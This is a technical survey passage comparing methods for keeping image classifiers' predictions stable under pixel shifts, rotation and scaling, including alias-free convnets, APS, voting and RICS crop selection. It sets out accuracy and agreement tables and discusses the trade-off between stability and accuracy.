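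The table gives accuracy and agreement in per cent under cyclic shifts. "Worst case" is accuracy under the most damaging half-pixel or whole-pixel shift. The range of shifts tested was much wider for ConvNeXt than for XCiT, so worst-case figures can be compared only between versions of the same network.

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement, whole pixels | Agreement, half pixels | Worst case | Training hours |
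|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.12 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 73.65 | 84 |
| With APS | 82.11 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 79.68 | 93 |
| AFC | 81.04 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.04 | 418 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 71.3 | 69 |
| With APS | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free XCiT-Small | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 487 |

APS does better in the worst-case column than expected from its half-pixel agreement. Whole-pixel shifts don't change its predictions, so an adversary limited to half-pixel steps has only four distinct versions of the image to choose from. When the adversary could shift by finer fractions of a pixel, the ConvNeXt with APS fell to 76.31%, below the unmodified network's 77.82%, while the one with AFC stayed at 81.04%.

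The main drawback of alias-free networks is computing time. AFC took five times as long to train as the original and 6.6 times as long to label an image (9.16 milliseconds against 1.39). The alias-free transformer took seven times as long to train. Both papers attribute the extra time to the operations that move between grids, and more efficient code could reduce it considerably, according to *Alias-Free Convnets*.

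Adding AFC's changes one at a time shows how much instability remains after blurring. Changing the nonlinear steps to polynomials, filtering before subsampling and changing the normalisation raised agreement from 94.8% to 97.0%. Adding the finer grid around the nonlinear steps raised it to 100%, eliminating the remaining flips, which were more than half of the original number.

The transformer has no exact guarantee because it keeps its usual nonlinear function. Polynomials lowered its accuracy too much.

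### Cyclic guarantees and real cameras

AFC's guarantee covers shifts by any fraction of a pixel, but only if they are cyclic and use ideal interpolation. Some real movements have the same effect as a cyclic shift, such as an object moving within the frame against a uniform background, or a 360° camera turning horizontally. For an ordinary camera, *Alias-Free Convnets* acknowledges that no guarantee is possible, because the object can leave the frame.

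The alias-free models' improvement under crop shifts was measured in experiments. When an opponent could pick any crop shift of up to ten pixels in each direction, AFC was 2.9 points more accurate than the unmodified network and 2 points more accurate than APS. The alias-free transformer also did better than the original XCiT, its APS version and three other transformers under worst-case crop shifts of up to six pixels.

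### A cheaper change, and its limits

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* describes a simpler change to VGG-16, an old convolutional network that ends in layers with separate weights for every position. One version, "Final", replaces most of these layers with an average over all positions. Another, "Multi", averages the feature maps at several depths and passes all the averages to the last layer. The researchers tested shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction on 160 ImageNet classes.

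| Network | Average accuracy over all shifts | Average loss from shifting | Weights to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 64% | 0.09 | 5,243,040 |
| Final | 66.4% | 0.06 | 82,080 |
| Multi | 63.6% | 0.05 | 235,680 |

The abstract combines the 66.4% from one version with the 0.05 from the other. The test tiles the image before shifting it, which makes the shift cyclic, and it measures accuracy rather than agreement. Networks such as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt already end with an average, so this change should help them little. On MNIST, accuracy still rose and fell with the shift and peaked at multiples of the pooling width, as expected from aliasing.

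The change did not help with rotations of up to 20° or with scaling. The unmodified VGG-16 was slightly better than Final and Multi under rotation. Averaging discards a feature's position, but this does not help with rotation because a rotated feature no longer matches its filter.

### Building in rotation and scale

A developer can design a network to handle rotation by giving it rotated copies of every filter and combining their responses, for instance by keeping the largest. The edge filter discussed earlier has a response of $\cos\theta$ to an edge turned by $\theta$. With $N$ copies spaced evenly around the circle, every edge is within $180°/N$ of a copy, so the largest response is at least $\cos(180°/N)$.

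| Copies of the filter | Weakest response to an edge |
|---|---|
| 1 | no positive lower limit |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.98 |

Quarter turns are exact on a pixel grid, but other angles require interpolation, so invariance to them is only approximate. Computation in a layer grows with the number of rotated copies of each filter. Keeping only the largest response among these copies at the first layer would discard how edges are oriented relative to one another, which is part of an object's shape. Rotation-equivariant networks therefore keep the responses separate through several layers and combine them at the end.

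Scaling works similarly, with filters in several sizes. Unlike angles, sizes do not wrap around, so the filters can cover only a limited range, and an object smaller than the smallest filter has no good match.

A learned symmetry can work better than a built-in one. In the experiments of *Invariance-inducing regularization*, ordinary networks trained with the penalty withstood worst-case rotations and translations better than networks designed to be equivariant.

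### Voting over random transformations

Voting can also be used with a network that is already trained. The program labels several randomly transformed copies of the picture and returns the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues used rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5% of the image size. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Unaltered, single | Unaltered, vote | Grid search, single | Grid search, vote |
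|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 80.37 | 2.82 | 7.85 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.34 | 93.38 | 69.17 | 77.33 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 73.19 | 31.42 | 40.21 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96 | 72.44 | 32.90 | 44.46 |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.14 | 74.92 | 52.76 | 56.45 |

Voting helps only if the network labels most of the transformed copies correctly. The standard CIFAR-10 network classifies rotated images poorly, so voting lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points. On MNIST, voting even lowered the standard network's accuracy under the grid search, from 26.02% to 18.80%. By contrast, the ImageNet network trained with random augmentation gained 6.5 points on unaltered images, because the transformed copies resemble its training images.

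The running time grows with the number of copies. Because the transformations are drawn at random, a close vote can also change when the program labels the same file twice. Using the same list of transformations for every picture avoids this. This simple form of voting has no guarantee, unlike the randomized smoothing described earlier.

### Choosing the crop by a fixed rule

Shifman and Weiss proposed Robust Inference by Crop Selection (RICS) to make predictions more stable without retraining the network or running it more than once. RICS scores every possible crop of the picture using only the pixels in that crop, then passes the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest. The crop doesn't need to be centred on the object, as long as RICS selects the same one again.

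The scoring rule can therefore be arbitrary. In one version, the program multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products, divides the sum by a constant and keeps the remainder. Another version uses a filter that responds to large blobs.

The theorem behind RICS comes from counting crops. An image $n$ pixels wide has $m = n - k + 1$ positions for a crop of width $k$ along each axis. If an opponent can shift the picture by up to $\Delta$ pixels in any direction, there are $m + 2\Delta$ positions per axis in all the shifted pictures together, and every one of those pictures contains the middle $m - 2\Delta$. If the highest-scoring crop lies among these shared positions, every shifted picture yields the same crop. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, then

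$$P(\text{same label after every shift}) \ge \left(\frac{m - 2\Delta}{m + 2\Delta}\right)^2$$

Shifman and Weiss used crops of 140 pixels from images of 224, so $m$ is 85. The limit is $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%, for one-pixel shifts and 42.3% for nine-pixel shifts. It applies across many pictures and doesn't guarantee the result for any particular one. It also assumes that the rule behaves as if it were random, which may not quite be true because neighbouring crops share most of their pixels.

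DINOv2 without RICS already keeps its label on 93.45% of images under the worst one-pixel shift, which is more than the theorem guarantees with RICS. The argument for using RICS on this model therefore depends on the measured results. The table shows these for the random pattern, as the percentage of label changes under crop shifts.

| Model | Accuracy | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
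|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 2.40 | 6.55 | 4.13 | 15.84 |
| DINOv2 with RICS | 82.66 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 2.60 | 10.12 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 2.08 | 5.65 | 3.67 | 14.35 |
| ConvNeXt-L with RICS | 78.10 | 0.64 | 1.72 | 3.74 | 13.80 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 | 3.90 | 10.21 | 7.21 | 24.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T with RICS | 73.31 | 0.86 | 2.30 | 4.66 | 17.37 |

RICS removed about 80% of DINOv2's label changes for one-pixel shifts but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. The two ConvNeXt models lost about 5 points, although Shifman and Weiss call the loss of accuracy negligible for any base classifier. The chosen crop covers only 39% of the image, and losing the rest apparently lowers DINOv2's accuracy less than ConvNeXt's. For ConvNeXt-L, RICS removed almost none of the label changes for nine-pixel shifts.

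Larger crops would preserve accuracy but weaken the guarantee. With the usual 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, $m$ is only 33, and the limit for one-pixel shifts is 78.4%.

RICS can also include crops that wrap around the edges. A cyclic shift by whole pixels then leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the program always picks the same one and agreement is 100%. With the blob filter, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.9%. The method does not yet handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Neither theorem covers rotation or scaling, because these change the pixels in every crop and so change all the scores.

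### Turning the picture to a standard pose

RICS in effect standardises the picture's position, and a program can try to standardise its angle too. One way is to compute the average direction in which brightness increases and turn the picture until that direction points up. Rotating the original picture by 10° also rotates the average direction by 10°, so the correction cancels the rotation. The network should train on pictures standardised in the same way, or most pictures it receives will be at angles that were rare in its training data.

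*Training or Architecture?* found that the result is not exact on a pixel grid. A more basic weakness is that when brightness increases about equally in all directions, the average is close to zero, so a tiny change in the picture can change the average's direction by a large angle. The correction then creates a large rotation where there was almost none.

A second network could estimate the angle instead, but the one described earlier from *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* was off by nearly 3° on average, and JPEG compression made it much worse. Using this network to correct a 2° camera tilt would probably make the tilt worse. Standardising makes more sense for pictures that can be at any angle, such as microscope images, than for small tilts.

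### What each remedy covers

The accuracy column shows the change on unaltered images, in percentage points, across the results above.

| Remedy | Movements it helps with | Guarantee | Accuracy | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | those used in training | none | −10.0 to +0.2 | little |
| Worst-of-10 training | those used in training | none | −1.3 to +0.2 | training × 6 |
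| Blur before subsampling | shifts, and partly rotation and scaling | none | 0.0 to +2.0 on ImageNet | up to about 12% per image |
| APS | shifts | cyclic, whole pixels | −2.0 to 0.0 | training × 1.1 to 1.4 |
| AFC | shifts | cyclic, any fraction of a pixel | −1.1 | training × 5, use × 6.6 |
| Alias-free transformer | shifts | none exact | −0.2 to +0.1 | training × 7 |
| Voting | those in the vote | none | −12.3 to +6.5 | use × number of copies |
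| RICS | shifts | cyclic exact; crop shifts for a share of images | −5.4 to −0.2 | one large filter |

Worst-of-10 training has the best evidence for handling a camera that tilts by a few degrees, although the tests covered rotations of up to 30° and used older networks. RICS is the obvious candidate for handling small shifts when the model can't be retrained. Several remedies also work together. Engstrom and colleagues got their best grid-search result on CIFAR-10, 81.52%, by combining voting with worst-of-10 training over a slightly wider range.

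### Must stability cost accuracy?

Several results show that greater stability need not lower accuracy. Blurring improved both stability and accuracy in every ImageNet network that Zhang tried, and worst-of-10 training did not lower accuracy on ImageNet. AFC did lose accuracy, and *Alias-Free Convnets* attributes most of the loss to the new normalisation. The change that made AFC exactly invariant raised its accuracy from 80.66% to 81.04%.

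More stable labels are not always worth a loss of accuracy. ConvNeXt-L without RICS is right both before and after a random one-pixel shift on at least 83.47 − 2.08 = 81.39% of images. With RICS, it can be right both times on at most 78.10%, its accuracy before the shift. Its answers change less often, but it gives fewer pairs of correct ones. For DINOv2, the possible ranges overlap, so the published figures don't settle the question. (The comparison is rough, as before, because the samples for accuracy and agreement differ.)

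Stability under rotation conflicts with accuracy when an object's pose helps identify its class. Suppose two kinds of bird look alike and are equally common, but 90% of the pictures of one kind show it head down, compared with 10% for the other. A classifier that uses the pose is right 90% of the time, while one that ignores it is right 50% of the time. Stability under a 5° turn should reduce accuracy very little, because a 5° turn doesn't make an upright bird look upside down.

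No useful classifier can be stable under every small movement of every picture. If a camera pans from an otter to a teapot in 300 one-pixel steps, a classifier that labels both correctly must change its label at least once, a rate of at least 0.3%. The pictures in Shifman and Weiss's test kept the labelled object in view throughout, so correct labelling required no changes, yet DINOv2 changed its label on 2.4% of them.
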